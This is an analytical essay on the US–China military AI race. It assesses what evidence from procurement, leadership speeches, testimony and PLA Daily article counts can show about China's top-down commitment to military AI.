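# The US–China military AI race and the evidence for China's top-down commitment

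## The two militaries and what they use AI for

American officials, executives and analysts often say that China's leadership is fully committed to military artificial intelligence (AI) and can make the whole system follow. Frank O'Donnell, a research adviser at the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, told Euronews (2026) that Xi Jinping himself believes AI to be the key to global power in the 21st century. He may well be right, but outsiders can only judge from speeches, appointments, purchases and weapons, all of which can mislead. Any test of these claims has to start with what the two armed forces do with AI and who in each country gets to decide.

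### What armed forces use AI for

Much military AI is data processing. Armed forces collect more text, imagery and recorded speech than their analysts can review, so they have an obvious use for AI that sorts intelligence. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposal from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. These are public notices of what a military unit wants to buy, and they do not show that anything was delivered. One was for software to translate Ukrainian texts, documents and images quickly. Another was for a tool that recognizes the voices of key leaders in recordings.

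A decision-support system goes further by sorting data and proposing options to a commander, who decides. The United States has the Maven Smart System, and Israel and Ukraine have their own. Two writers from an air defence brigade describe a Chinese version in one of the roughly 100 articles that Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (2026) reviewed for the think tank RAND in *The People’s Liberation Army’s Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence*. In their description, headquarters issues a live list of targets, and software compares the available weapons, estimates the damage each would do and assigns the strikes, much as a taxi app assigns drivers. Because the software assigns the strikes by itself, it goes beyond decision support. Probasco and colleagues add that the PLA has a particular reason to want such tools, because it regards its own officers as a weak point.

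Finding targets is a separate use, though the software overlaps. The US military divides targeting into six steps: find the object, fix its identity and location, track it, choose a weapon and a moment, strike, and assess the damage. Military writers call this sequence a kill chain. Most of the Chinese targeting notices concern the first three steps. A typical request is for software that picks out a submarine's sound in sonar data. Wang and colleagues think AI suits these early steps much better than the later ones, where a system needs some working model of the world to choose well. They were judging the AI of late 2025, so their assessment may no longer hold.

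Drones get most of the attention. In January 2026, Chinese state television showed researchers from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology testing software that lets one operator control more than 200 drones, which fly in formation and divide up tasks such as scouting several targets at once. This was a test, and the state broadcaster chose what to show. The Department of War's yearly report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), found that the unmanned systems China advertised in 2024 as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions.

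Logistics is probably an easier use of AI. A model can estimate when an engine part will fail, so that a unit can replace it before the vehicle breaks down. The Strategist, the commentary site of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, describes PLA units using AI for this and for forecasting demand and planning routes. But Wang and colleagues noticed that Chinese media cover AI in logistics in a depth they rarely give to weapons, so a large number of articles on the subject may only reflect what censors allow.

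The Department of War found that hackers with links to the Chinese state have used AI in cyber operations to scout networks and to help trick people into giving up access. Its example of an influence operation is Spamouflage, a network of fake social media accounts that tried in August 2024 to spread a fabricated video of the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., taking drugs. The department links Spamouflage to China's Ministry of Public Security, a police ministry, so the case is some evidence of how the Chinese state uses AI but very little evidence of how the PLA does.

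### Who commands and who buys

The PLA answers to the Communist Party rather than to the state. Xi, the party's general secretary, also chairs the Central Military Commission, the party body that heads the PLA. Below the commission, the army, navy, air force and rocket force raise and equip troops, while five regional theatre commands would direct them in a war. Political commissars represent the party at lower levels. Dong Jun, who became defence minister in December 2023, did not get a seat on the commission, and the Department of War describes the minister as the PLA's top diplomat.

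The commission has also taken more direct control of some of the most data-heavy work. In April 2024 it dissolved the Strategic Support Force, which had handled space, cyber and electronic warfare since 2016. Three smaller forces, for aerospace, cyberspace and information support, now report directly to the commission. By October 2026 the commission had one general left, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

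Buying is less centralized than command, so an order from Xi passes through many more levels to reach the office that chooses a software supplier than to reach a theatre commander. The commission has an Equipment Development Department for weapons procurement, and the services buy equipment too, but units and military institutes also publish their own procurement notices. The traditional sellers are large state-owned defence conglomerates, though universities and private technology firms now compete for some of the AI work. China's legislature, the National People's Congress, approves a defence budget each year, but the government publishes no figures for procurement or for research and development.

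In the United States, the president is commander-in-chief and a civilian secretary runs the Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which has also used the name Department of War since September 2025). Regional and functional commands do the fighting, while the army, navy, air force and other services do most of the buying. The big difference from China is that Congress has to authorize programmes and vote the money, and it can refuse. It also requires reports from the Pentagon, including, for the past 25 years, the one on China's military. The military buys from private companies, which range from old aircraft and missile makers to software firms such as Palantir, which builds the Maven Smart System. To get the whole American system to follow on military AI, a president would need votes in Congress and willing contractors as well as orders.

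### What the PLA means by intelligentization

Chinese leaders describe the modernization of the PLA in three stages, which Wang and colleagues define. Mechanization means getting modern weapons that match those of other major militaries in number and quality. Informatization means connecting those weapons and collecting digital data from them. Intelligentization means using AI to manage that data, automate weapons and speed up decisions. For a destroyer, mechanization gives the navy a modern ship, informatization shares the ship's radar picture with other units over a network, and intelligentization adds software that works out what the picture means and what to do about it.

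The stages overlap in practice. The PLA's official goal for 2027, which the party made public in October 2020, is to speed up the "integrated development" of all three. The PLA also aims to basically complete military modernization by 2035 and to have "world-class" forces by 2049. These goals are too imprecise for outsiders to check, and the Department of War notes that China has not published important requirements behind the 2027 goal.

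Writers also disagree about how much the third term, intelligentization, covers. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, defines it in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) as the concept of using weapons systems based on AI. A warehouse that reorders its own spare parts would count as progress under the broader RAND definition but not under Takagi's. Whether someone says the PLA is intelligentizing quickly or slowly may therefore depend on which definition they use.

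The PLA wants AI partly to support system destruction warfare, which the Pentagon regards as probably China's main theory of how to fight. The aim is to paralyse an enemy by hitting the points that hold its forces together, such as communication networks, sensors and command posts. For example, a warship may rely on a satellite to spot a target, a data link to carry the target's position and a headquarters to give the order to fire. If an attacker blinds the satellite or jams the link, the ship's missiles may be useless even though the ship is undamaged. Since 2021 PLA writers have discussed a companion concept, multi-domain precision warfare, in which AI searches data from land, sea, air, space and computer networks to find such weak points in the American system and help commanders strike them quickly.

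If PLA officers think that wars depend on who handles information better, they have a professional reason to want AI whatever Xi tells them. The PLA's AI purchases are then weaker evidence that Xi is driving the effort. The theory also implies a weakness for the PLA, which would depend on its own data links. Wang and colleagues found many military journal articles on the need to strengthen communication between unmanned systems and sensors, and concluded that the PLA has not solved the problem.

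The second idea, military-civil fusion, is China's policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. Probasco and colleagues say it matters for AI because the state defence conglomerates have struggled to develop the technology, so the PLA looks to commercial companies. How well the policy works in practice has to be judged from procurement records.

### From 2017 to 2026

Both countries' current efforts date roughly from 2017, when the Pentagon set up Project Maven to identify objects in drone video with software, and China's government issued a national AI plan that called for civilian and military researchers to share results. China set its 2027 goal in 2020. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, citing Chinese military AI as one reason, and Xi told a party congress that the armed forces must study "intelligent warfare". In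 November 2024 Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's leadership adopted an "AI-first" strategy in January 2026. On 5 March China's government submitted its draft five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 to the legislature, as the defence publisher Janes reported. US forces used Maven in that year's war with Iran. Associated Press' *China elevates a military general to the Politburo* (2026) reports that the party promoted a general to its Politburo in late October.

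### Why outsiders rely on public evidence

China keeps secret much that other countries publish. It does not release its military strategic guidelines, which set out what the PLA should prepare for, and sometimes it withholds even the names of commanders. In November 2026, observers identified the new theatre chiefs from their insignia and seating at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026).

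Intelligence agencies know more, but they publish mostly conclusions. The Department of War qualifies its findings with words like "probably" and "almost certainly" but leaves out the underlying intelligence, so readers can't check them. Public documents can be checked in principle, but they can also disappear. Probasco and colleagues gave no references for individual notices, partly because the notices were no longer online. A genuine document may also be unrepresentative. Wang and colleagues warn that what PLA academics publish may not match what PLA units do.

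The United States publishes far more than China, in budget documents, contract databases, hearings and court filings, but it has classified programmes too. CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* describes how hard it is to establish where either military stands on AI, let alone compare them directly. Much of the English-language research on the PLA comes from American institutions, and the best-known annual survey comes from the Pentagon, whose budget depends partly on how threatening China appears.

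The public evidence falls into several kinds, which run roughly from what leaders say to what their forces do:

- speeches, party documents and articles in the military press
- signs of whether anyone carries out the orders, such as appointments, corruption cases and the PLA's complaints about itself
- procurement records, meaning requests for proposal and the contract award notices that name a winning supplier
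- budgets, and outside estimates of what the budgets omit
- access to advanced chips and to capable AI models
- weapons and software that ordinary units have received, and their use in exercises or combat
- the timing of each side's moves, which may show whether one is reacting to the other

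## Turning the claim of full commitment into statements that can be tested

This evidence is of little use until it is clear what people are claiming. The commitment claim is that China's leadership fully backs military AI and can make the system follow. Few people state it explicitly, and some of the best-known versions are mostly about American slowness or computer chips.

### Who makes the claim

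Nicolas Chaillan, the first chief software officer of the US Air Force, resigned in 2021 in protest at the slow pace of change. On 11 October, DW's *US has lost AI race with China, ex-Pentagon chief says* (2021) reported that he had told the Financial Times the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years" and that the race was "already over". Soon afterwards he posted a correction on LinkedIn, reproduced in Overt Defense's *Former Air Force Chief Software Officer*, saying "I never said we lost." He wrote that he had meant America would have no chance in 15 years if it didn't wake up, but that China was already leading in AI and cyber.

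If the newspaper quoted him accurately, the correction is hard to reconcile with "already over". Still, it replaces a verdict with a conditional forecast that runs to 2036, which can't be judged right or wrong yet. He relied mostly on what he had seen at the Pentagon, such as officers with no IT experience running IT programmes, which is decent evidence of American slowness but hardly any evidence of what Xi wants.

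Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, went further. "AI is China's Apollo Project," he told a House subcommittee on 18 July 2023, according to the transcript in the House Armed Services Committee's *Man and Machine* (2024). His company prepares training data for AI, and its customers include the Pentagon, the Army and the Air Force. He cited an investor trip to China four years earlier, Xi's call for China to be in the front ranks of AI research, 79 Chinese language models, the PLA's work on drone swarms and adaptive radar, and a comparison of the two governments' spending. Only some of this concerns the armed forces. At the same hearing, Klon Kitchen of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, was more confident and thought that generative AI might be moving the advantage back to the United States.

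The Foreign Policy Research Institute, a Philadelphia think tank, published the fullest version of the claim in January 2026. *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* describes a "whole-of-nation diffusion model" in which Xi drives military-civil fusion from the top and the PLA acquires commercial techniques through procurement. Its main evidence is a CSET study of 2,857 contract award notices from 2023 and 2024. Such notices can't show that Xi's direction caused the awards, or that the PLA then spread the tools through its units. The institute also concedes that open sources reveal no single Chinese counterpart to the Pentagon's "pace-setting projects", seven flagship AI efforts that the rest of the department has to imitate.

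Matt Pottinger, who was deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term, now holds posts at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies and the Hoover Institution. In *Winning the AI Arms Race Against the Chinese Communist Party*, Pottinger (2026) urged a House committee to reverse the decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China, arguing that they would strengthen almost everything the PLA does, from nuclear weapons to drones. He cited Xi's instruction to the Politburo to "face up to the gap" and large chip subsidies as signs of how seriously Beijing takes AI. He also said that China, despite this determination, is falling further behind in computing power.

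Pentagon officials tend to talk about what China's system could do. GovCIO Media & Research's *U.S. Faces New Era of AI-Driven Conflict with China* quotes Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, as saying, "When they make something a national priority, they can dictate top down." At a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing on 19 May, he said that America's adversaries were investing heavily and moving with purpose, but he did not single out China (transcript, *To Receive Testimony on the Science and Technology Priorities*, 2026). In August, the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti ran a headline saying that China could overtake the United States (*Китай может обойти США в технологической гонке по ИИ, заявили в Пентагоне*, 2026). The article's quotation from Michael is again conditional, saying that American superiority would be at risk if the United States did not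 lead.

The Pentagon's December 2025 report on China is even more measured. DefenseScoop (2025), a trade news site, highlighted its finding that Beijing continued in 2024 to invest in AI for drones, intelligence, decision-making and cyber operations. California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military* quotes its judgement that China expects "intelligentized" warfare to be the next revolution in military affairs. Neither finding amounts to full commitment. A stronger statement about what the PLA already has comes from a private consultant, Mulvenon (2025), who told senators in *China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that open sources show the PLA "already implementing and deploying these AI systems throughout its military".

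All of these people have interests. Chaillan left with grievances, Alexandr Wang asked for spending on the kind of data his company sells, Pottinger wants tighter export controls, and Michael's office needs money from Congress. These interests don't make them wrong. People who deal with the Pentagon every day know things outsiders don't, and someone who sincerely thought China was ahead might well take a job or start a company for that reason.

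A person's interests are mainly a reason to examine their evidence more closely and to notice when they admit something inconvenient. Alexandr Wang agreed at his hearing that the United States attracted the best AI scientists and had the leading AI chip company, which weakened his case for alarm. Pottinger's admission about computing power is less significant because it supports his argument that export controls work.

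### Five statements

The commitment claim is easier to test in five parts:

- **Priority:** China's leaders rank military AI near the top of what they want.
- **Resources:** money and skilled people follow.
- **Execution:** the organisation carries out what the leaders decide.
- **Results:** working systems reach ordinary units.
- **Comparison:** China is more committed than the United States, or further along.

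Recent American experience suggests that one of these does not always lead to the next. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed the "AI-first" strategy, but "the budget did not follow", according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. That may be too harsh, since Congress had already voted billions for unmanned systems. But signing the strategy and paying for it were clearly separate decisions. Xi could likewise demand AI while the PLA's services keep spending their money on ships and missiles.

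Money doesn't guarantee execution either. Michael (2026) told the House in *Science and Technology Posture* that he had inherited a list of 14 "critical technology areas", which "made true prioritization impossible". He has since cut the list to six. The department's laboratories and innovation agencies had also followed separate strategies, duplicated each other's work and often failed to get technology to the troops.

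Mulvenon says that Beijing has issued widespread directives to use Chinese technology, but that the PLA still designs American technology into its systems because it performs better. If he is right, units are disobeying the leadership and may be getting better equipment as a result.

An organisation can also do everything its leaders ask and end up with software that doesn't work. Wang and colleagues, the RAND team, found PLA writers worrying about scarce data, weak algorithms and commanders who know little about AI. A brigade might buy a target-recognition tool on schedule but lack the combat data to train it, because the PLA last fought a major war in 1979. Progress can also continue when the leadership is in turmoil. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, summarises the December 2025 report as showing that the PLA kept moving towards its 2027 goal while purges disrupted its leadership.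 That finding covers the PLA as a whole, so it may not hold for AI.

Even if working systems reach PLA units, the United States could still have more of them, or better ones. One half of the comparison statement can also be true and the other false, since a country that is behind may try harder for that reason. Yusuf Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, told Congress that China's "ambitions outstrip its abilities". He was talking about AI in general, but someone who thought the same of the PLA could consistently accept the priority statement and reject the results statement.

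### What would count for and against each statement

| Statement | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Priority | Xi and the Central Military Commission return to military AI for years, set deadlines for it and favour it over rival programmes | Leaders list it among many technologies, or drop it when it competes with something else |
| Resources | AI's share of procurement and research money rises, and trained specialists fill the posts | The share stays flat, the money goes to civilian projects or the posts stay empty |
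| Execution | Services and theatre commands buy systems that work together, share data and meet deadlines | Units duplicate purchases or ignore directives, and inspectors find faked progress |
| Results | Ordinary units use the systems in exercises or combat, including against jamming and deception | Systems appear only in parades, tests and television reports, or operators stop using them |
| Comparison | One measure, applied to both countries over the same period, favours China | The same measure favours the United States or shows little difference |

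The last row is probably the hardest to fill. On 14 May 2026 Michael told a House subcommittee that more than 1.4 million people had used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for commercial language models. Stanley (2026), in *Science and Technology Posture Hearing*, told the same subcommittee that day that it had over 1.2 million users. Cameron Stanley is the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, and his office runs the platform. The two counts may come from different weeks. A matching Chinese figure would have to come from the PLA, and nobody outside could check how it defined a user. The number of users is also only a weak measure of results, since drafting a letter with a chatbot is very different from finding a target while an enemy jams the radio.

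### Why costly acts tell more than words

Evidence that a leader has given up money, equipment or a loyal ally for the sake of AI deserves more weight than speeches. Saying that AI matters is easy, so leaders will say it whether or not they mean it, but a leader who didn't care much about AI would avoid such losses.

Pottinger says Beijing set aside nearly $70 billion for its chip industry in December 2025, on top of an estimated $145 billion since 2014. He reads the money as a sign of "deep frustration" on Xi's part. The sums do suggest that Beijing badly wants its own chips, but they are much weaker evidence of its interest in military AI, because chips also go into phones, cars and civilian data centres. American export controls give Beijing another strong reason to pay, and the subsidies would make sense even if the PLA had no interest in AI.

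Cutting a popular shipbuilding programme to pay for targeting software would be better evidence of commitment, as would dismissing a well-connected general for failing to deliver that software. The sacrifice also has to be made by the person whose commitment is in doubt. A provincial official who builds a data centre with public money mostly shows what the official thinks Beijing wants to see.

### What missing evidence can show

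Often there is no evidence to weigh. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) published testimony warning that military AI is mostly intangible, changes quickly and, in China's case, remains "shrouded in secrecy". When evidence is missing, it is easy to conclude wrongly that China is fully committed or that it is not.

The absence of public evidence for a capability is more informative when the capability would be hard to hide. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that ordinary PLA units have a certain AI tool, and a search finds no public trace of it. If such a tool would leave traces nine times out of ten, the chance should fall to about 9%. If it would leave them only one time in ten, the chance should fall only to about 47%. Thousands of drones in ordinary brigades are like the first case, because they would probably turn up in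 photographs, exercises and contracts. Software on a closed network at a theatre headquarters is more like the second.

A search that finds no contracts for headquarters software doesn't show that the PLA lacks it or is hiding it. If published contracts count as proof of commitment and missing contracts count as proof of secrecy, no evidence could contradict the claim of commitment.

Officials with security clearances may know more. At the Senate Armed Services Committee's May 2026 hearing, Senator Elissa Slotkin mentioned a recent classified briefing on the AI race and said that, as she understood it, the Chinese were about 6 to 12 months behind. She may be right, but she didn't say what she was measuring, and nobody without a clearance can tell how much of the estimate came from the briefing.

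### Military AI is not the same as the race to human-level AI

Slotkin was probably talking about the most capable general models, since she compared AI to the nuclear race and said it matters who gets to the most capable AI first. Many people hope or fear that such models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly, AI that can match people at most kinds of mental work. A government can pursue military AI without racing towards AGI, and vice versa.

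Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI as a general-purpose technology to improve manufacturing, health care, research and government services, and are not aiming at AGI (Chan 2026, *China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge*). Some Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, do talk about AGI. Chan discussed the armed forces separately, saying that China's military and security agencies have long wanted AI for both defence and offence.

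Even if Chan is right, China isn't necessarily relaxed about military AI, because software that picks a submarine's sound out of sonar data doesn't need to match a human at anything else. Chan reports that the American companies Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026. This shows how committed those companies are to AI, but it is almost no evidence of the Pentagon's commitment. Much of Alexandr Wang's evidence from 2023, including the 79 language models and Xi's remark about research, also concerns AI in general rather than military AI.

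The two overlap in practice because armed forces can adapt general models. The Pentagon does so with GenAI.mil, and Mulvenon says that the PLA is integrating language models too. In 2023, Alexandr Wang told the House Armed Services Committee that commercial models would do badly on military problems because their training included essentially no military data. Models have improved so much since then that the link between general and military capability is probably stronger now. A lead in general models could become a military lead, but only if the armed forces use the models.

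### Do Western accounts exaggerate the plan?

*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* argues, citing earlier work by the political scientist Jinghan Zeng, that analysts often oversimplify China's AI strategy as a top-down geopolitical masterplan. The study examines 140 Chinese articles on military AI from 1988 to 2022, mostly by officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics. Ninety mention the United States. The writers describe China's progress in military AI as "relatively lagging behind" and discuss catching up far more than overtaking. Some openly dissent, as when Li Hao and Du Yanbo warned in 2022 that hasty adoption could bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder".

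This helps correct the claim that China has already won. But writers in both China and America may have something to gain from saying that their own side is behind. One of the most urgent calls to catch up in the study comes from an employee of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state defence conglomerate that could expect to build what he was calling for. The sample also ends in 2022 and includes only articles with both "intelligent" and "military" in the title, which probably favours enthusiasts.

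Defenders of the commitment claim can reasonably reply that the objection is mainly about national AI strategy, in which ministries, local governments and private companies all have their own aims. The PLA's chain of command ends at Xi, so military policy could be focused even if civilian policy is messy. Wang and colleagues describe intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities. They also found that PLA Daily, the armed forces' official newspaper, ran one or two articles a month on AI in kill chains between January 2024 and July 2025. Admitting weakness doesn't count against commitment either, since leaders who think they are behind have good reason to push for faster progress.

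The reply seems right about priority. It is much weaker on execution, because the PLA depends on universities and private companies for much of its AI, and critics say Beijing doesn't fully direct either. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's "whole-of-nation" model requires both priority and execution.

### Sorting one sentence

Stanley testified to the House on 14 May 2026 that experts estimate the Chinese state has invested "upwards of $150–300 billion" in the energy and computing infrastructure behind AI in recent decades. He compared this with "tens of billions" in coordinated federal investment in the United States. The comparison sounds like strong support for the commitment claim.

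The spending estimate mainly supports the statement about resources, but it covers AI in general, and power stations and data centres serve factories and hospitals as well as armies. Stanley doesn't name the experts behind the estimate, and the top of their range is twice the bottom. If "recent decades" means 20 years, the total comes to between $7.5 billion and $15 billion a year. The spending also gives a little support to the statement about priority, since governments rarely spend that much on things they don't care about, but it doesn't show how the PLA ranks against other uses of AI.

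The sentence is not about execution or results. A data centre might never run a military program, and the PLA might lack the staff to use it. Stanley went on to say that American forces "excel at adoption and fielding". If anything, that suggests China is behind on results, although he is not a neutral judge of his own department.

Stanley's comparison is not decisive because it counts only public money, and private companies build most of America's data centres. Earlier in the same testimony, he puts private capital spending on AI infrastructure at more than $400 billion in 2025 alone, which exceeds the top of his range for Chinese state spending over decades. Chinese companies also invest, but on a smaller scale. Chan puts Alibaba's plans at over $53 billion across three years.

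Comparing public money still has some value, because a government may find it easier to direct infrastructure that it paid for. But investment totals can't show whether Beijing can turn these data centres to the PLA's use, which depends on execution. Stanley was also asking Congress to support a network of military computing centres, and a large Chinese investment figure helps to justify that request.

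## Reading what China's leaders and military press say

The leadership's texts are mostly relevant to the priority statement. Quotations are plentiful, but English-speaking readers can find a sentence from Xi, an unsigned editorial and a colonel's essay all introduced as "China says", though they deserve very different weights.

### How analysts rank Chinese texts

Analysts often start from a scheme by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and Michael Swaine of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) explains that Miller and Swaine judge a comment by the rank of whoever issues it. An editorial in People's Daily carries great weight because the newspaper belongs to the party's Central Committee. Articles under certain pen names, such as Zhong Sheng, which sounds like "voice of China", rank lower. Swaine first called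 these articles "quasi-authoritative" and later moved them to the top layer of the non-authoritative ones. Articles signed by individual scholars have even less authority. The Global Times, a commercial tabloid, doesn't represent its parent People's Daily at all, but foreign journalists quote it constantly because it reacts fast.

For military AI, the ranking runs roughly like this:

- Xi's speeches and the official readouts of Politburo meetings. A readout is a summary from Xinhua, the state news agency, so outsiders get selected sentences and no transcript.
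- Party congress reports, which the general secretary delivers every five years, and five-year plans. Many departments have a say in the wording, so a phrase that gets in has broad backing, but a great many phrases get in.
- Defence white papers, which the government writes partly for foreigners. The last general one came out in July 2019.
- Articles in PLA Daily.
- Journal articles by individual officers and engineers, such as the 59 that CSET used for its study of China's AI roadblocks.

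Articles in the PLA Daily are hard to classify as official policy or personal opinion. According to State Media Monitor's *People’s Liberation Army Daily* (2026), the newspaper is the organ of the Central Military Commission, and its staff depend on the military for their promotions. In a letter to the newspaper in December 2025, Xi reiterated that it belongs to the party. But many of its articles carry individual bylines. For example, Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University wrote the one that a volunteer translated as *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI*. The editors' approval shows that the writers' view was acceptable, but not that it was policy. The Jamestown Foundation's *China’s Evolving Perspectives on Network Warfare* similarly warns that a single PLA author's views may not reflect the institution's.

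Peter Mattis, in *Observations on PLA Studies*, recommends judging books by a test from the research organisation CNA, which gives more authority to a book with an editorial committee than to one with named individual authors. But the best textbooks are old. Lyle Morris (2026), in *The Blind Spots in Chinese Military Studies*, points out that the only authoritative textbook on how the PLA would fight a campaign dates from 2006, before the party had adopted intelligentization. PLA contacts also told him not to expect a new edition of the main strategy textbook.

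Morris also reports that sources are disappearing. The PLA has cut off access to its navy and air force newspapers, and a leading military journal seems to have stopped public distribution. In February 2025 China's internet regulator restricted what people may publish online about weapons tests, exercises and units. Analysts therefore rely more on PLA Daily, which Morris rates as one of the best open sources left, though he complains that it is full of political jargon and short on specifics. Given these restrictions, a drop in published detail after early 2025 would be weak evidence that the PLA was doing less.

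More authoritative sources also tend to be less detailed. Xi's statements are the best evidence of what the leadership wants, but he rarely says anything specific about software, and the engineers who do can't speak for him.

### The leadership's texts from 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan*, which aims to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Military-civil fusion is one of the plan's six main tasks. Under that heading the cabinet wants AI to support command decisions, war games and equipment. The plan sets targets in yuan for the size of the AI industry but none for the PLA. The cabinet doesn't command the PLA and could hardly give it targets, so their absence is not strong evidence that military AI was a low priority.

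Xi commands the armed forces, and in his report to the party congress in October 2017 he asked them to speed up the development of military intelligentization. He set a 2020 deadline for mechanization and goals for the PLA for 2035 and mid-century, but he mentioned intelligentization only in a phrase and set no separate date for it.

The 2019 defence white paper is more candid. It stated that warfare was becoming informatized and that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". It also admitted that the PLA had not finished mechanizing, urgently needed better information systems and risked falling further behind in technology. It gave no figures for AI spending and named no AI programme. Because the paper was meant partly for foreigners, the government may have understated Chinese strength to seem less threatening, but PLA authors writing for each other in those years made much the same complaints.

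Xi's formula of October 2020 calls for developing all three stages of modernization together, which put AI on the agenda before the two older stages were finished. The formula doesn't specify how to divide the money, so a navy that buys hulls, a headquarters that buys data links and an institute that buys algorithms can all say they are following it.

Xi went a little further in his report to the 2022 congress, calling for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat forces as well as telling the PLA to study intelligent warfare. The same passage also covers strategic deterrence, which mainly means nuclear weapons, and other new kinds of forces, and he did not say which should come first.

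On 7 March 2025 Xi spoke to the PLA's delegates at the National People's Congress about completing the armed forces' five-year plan, which ended that year, to a good standard and without corruption. He also called for faster ways to turn new civilian technology into fighting strength, which applies to AI but equally to satellites or new materials. When he met the delegates again on 7 March 2026, he stressed political loyalty, according to Xinhua's *Xi stresses enhancing political loyalty in military to advance defense modernization* (2026).

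The five-year plan that the government submitted to the legislature that same week is based on recommendations the Central Committee adopted in October 2025. In them, the committee calls for unmanned and intelligent forces, ways to counter such forces, and upgrades to traditional ones. It repeats the 2020 formula. The published recommendations contain no figure for how many intelligent systems the PLA should have by 2030.

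Lower-ranking writers often fill in what Xi leaves open. Liu reported in *Chinese military researchers zero in on AI-driven navy, space combat* that after Xi called for innovation and "new quality combat power", PLA researchers published a series in Study Times, a party newspaper, that singled out AI-driven naval warfare and combat in space. Their articles are decent evidence of what ambitious researchers took Xi to mean, but they don't show that he himself called for an AI-driven navy.

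This record gives the priority statement mixed support. Xi has returned to the subject for nine years, through two congresses and two planning cycles, which is hard to explain if he doesn't care about it. But the published deadlines apply to modernization as a whole, and he doesn't favour AI over a rival programme in any of these texts. Military AI rarely gets more than a few sentences, though the same is true of most weapons in documents that cover all of national policy.

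### The Politburo session of July 2026

The Politburo occasionally holds study sessions, where an expert or official gives a lecture. *Xi Jinping Emphasized the Need to Strengthen our Sense of Responsibility*, a translation from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, includes the translators' view that these sessions are important signals of the leadership's priorities. The session of 30 July 2026 was about the "high-quality" modernization of defence in general, though it attracted attention because Xi talked about AI. Sun Zheng, from the Central Military Commission's strategic planning office, gave the lecture.

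In Xinhua's English readout, *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Xi calls for "enhancing military application of unmanned intelligent technologies" and for more work on the network that links the forces, to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". The readout contains nothing else on AI, and in Chinese this passage is a single sentence.

Xinhua's Chinese readout puts party control of the armed forces and the fight against corruption before the sentence on AI, while the English version puts AI before both. The Chinese readout also ends with a passage relevant to military-civil fusion that is missing from the English version. In it, Xi asks for smoother cooperation between military and civilian authorities and tells ministries and local governments to support the armed forces strongly.

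News outlets then chose again what to emphasize. Reuters' *China’s Xi urges deeper anti-graft fight in military, Xinhua reports* (2026) led with corruption, while The Star's *Xi urges military to step up use of unmanned, AI technologies* (2026) led with AI. Both headlines are accurate, but someone who collected only headlines like the second would get the impression that every speech was about AI.

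The Politburo has held a study session on AI and at least two on the armed forces, but military AI was not the announced subject of any of them. The July 2024 session was on border, sea and air defence, and Xi asked for a "smart system" to guard the borders, as Amber Wang reported in *Xi Jinping calls for hi-tech ‘smart system’ to boost China’s border defence*. The April 2025 session was entirely on AI. Geopolitechs' *China Sets Ambitious Agenda for AI in High-Level CPC Politburo Study* gives its subject as the technology's development and regulation, and the lecturer was a university professor known for his work on self-driving vehicles. The January 2026 session was on industries of the future, according to CSIS.

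The word "gradually" seems to be weak evidence that Xi has become less enthusiastic about intelligentization, even though he wanted it to speed up in 2017 and 2022. He may want drones quickly and still accept that connecting them all into one system will take many years.

### What the counts in PLA Daily show

Top leaders' statements provide so little text that it makes sense to look for patterns in lower-level sources too. Jaehwan Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, reports on more than 145,000 PLA Daily articles from January 2018 to June 2026. Lim, a professor of international relations at Aoyama Gakuin University, narrowed them to about 57,000 that deal with AI, command or party control.

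He searched the full text of the articles for Chinese keywords and for combinations of phrases that appeared close together. Nobody sorted the articles by hand or with an automated classifier. He counted an article as affirming the commander's authority if it explicitly gave a human commander the final decision, or responsibility for it, with wording such as "the commander decides" or "human-in-the-loop".

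| PLA Daily articles | 2018 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention AI, intelligentization or unmanned systems | 967 | 2,513 | 2.6-fold |
| Assert the commander's final authority over AI | 45 | 153 | 3.4-fold |
| Link AI to training data or data quality | 9 | 77 | 8.6-fold |

Lim emphasises the 3.4-fold rise and concludes that the newspaper insists on human command more often the more it covers AI. This is true of the raw numbers, but a newspaper that prints many more articles on AI will print more of every kind, so the share is the better measure. Lim describes the 45 and the 153 as a subset of the articles on AI and command. If they also fall within the wider AI count, the share rose by roughly a third, from about 4.7% (45 of 967) to about 6.1% (153 of 2,513).

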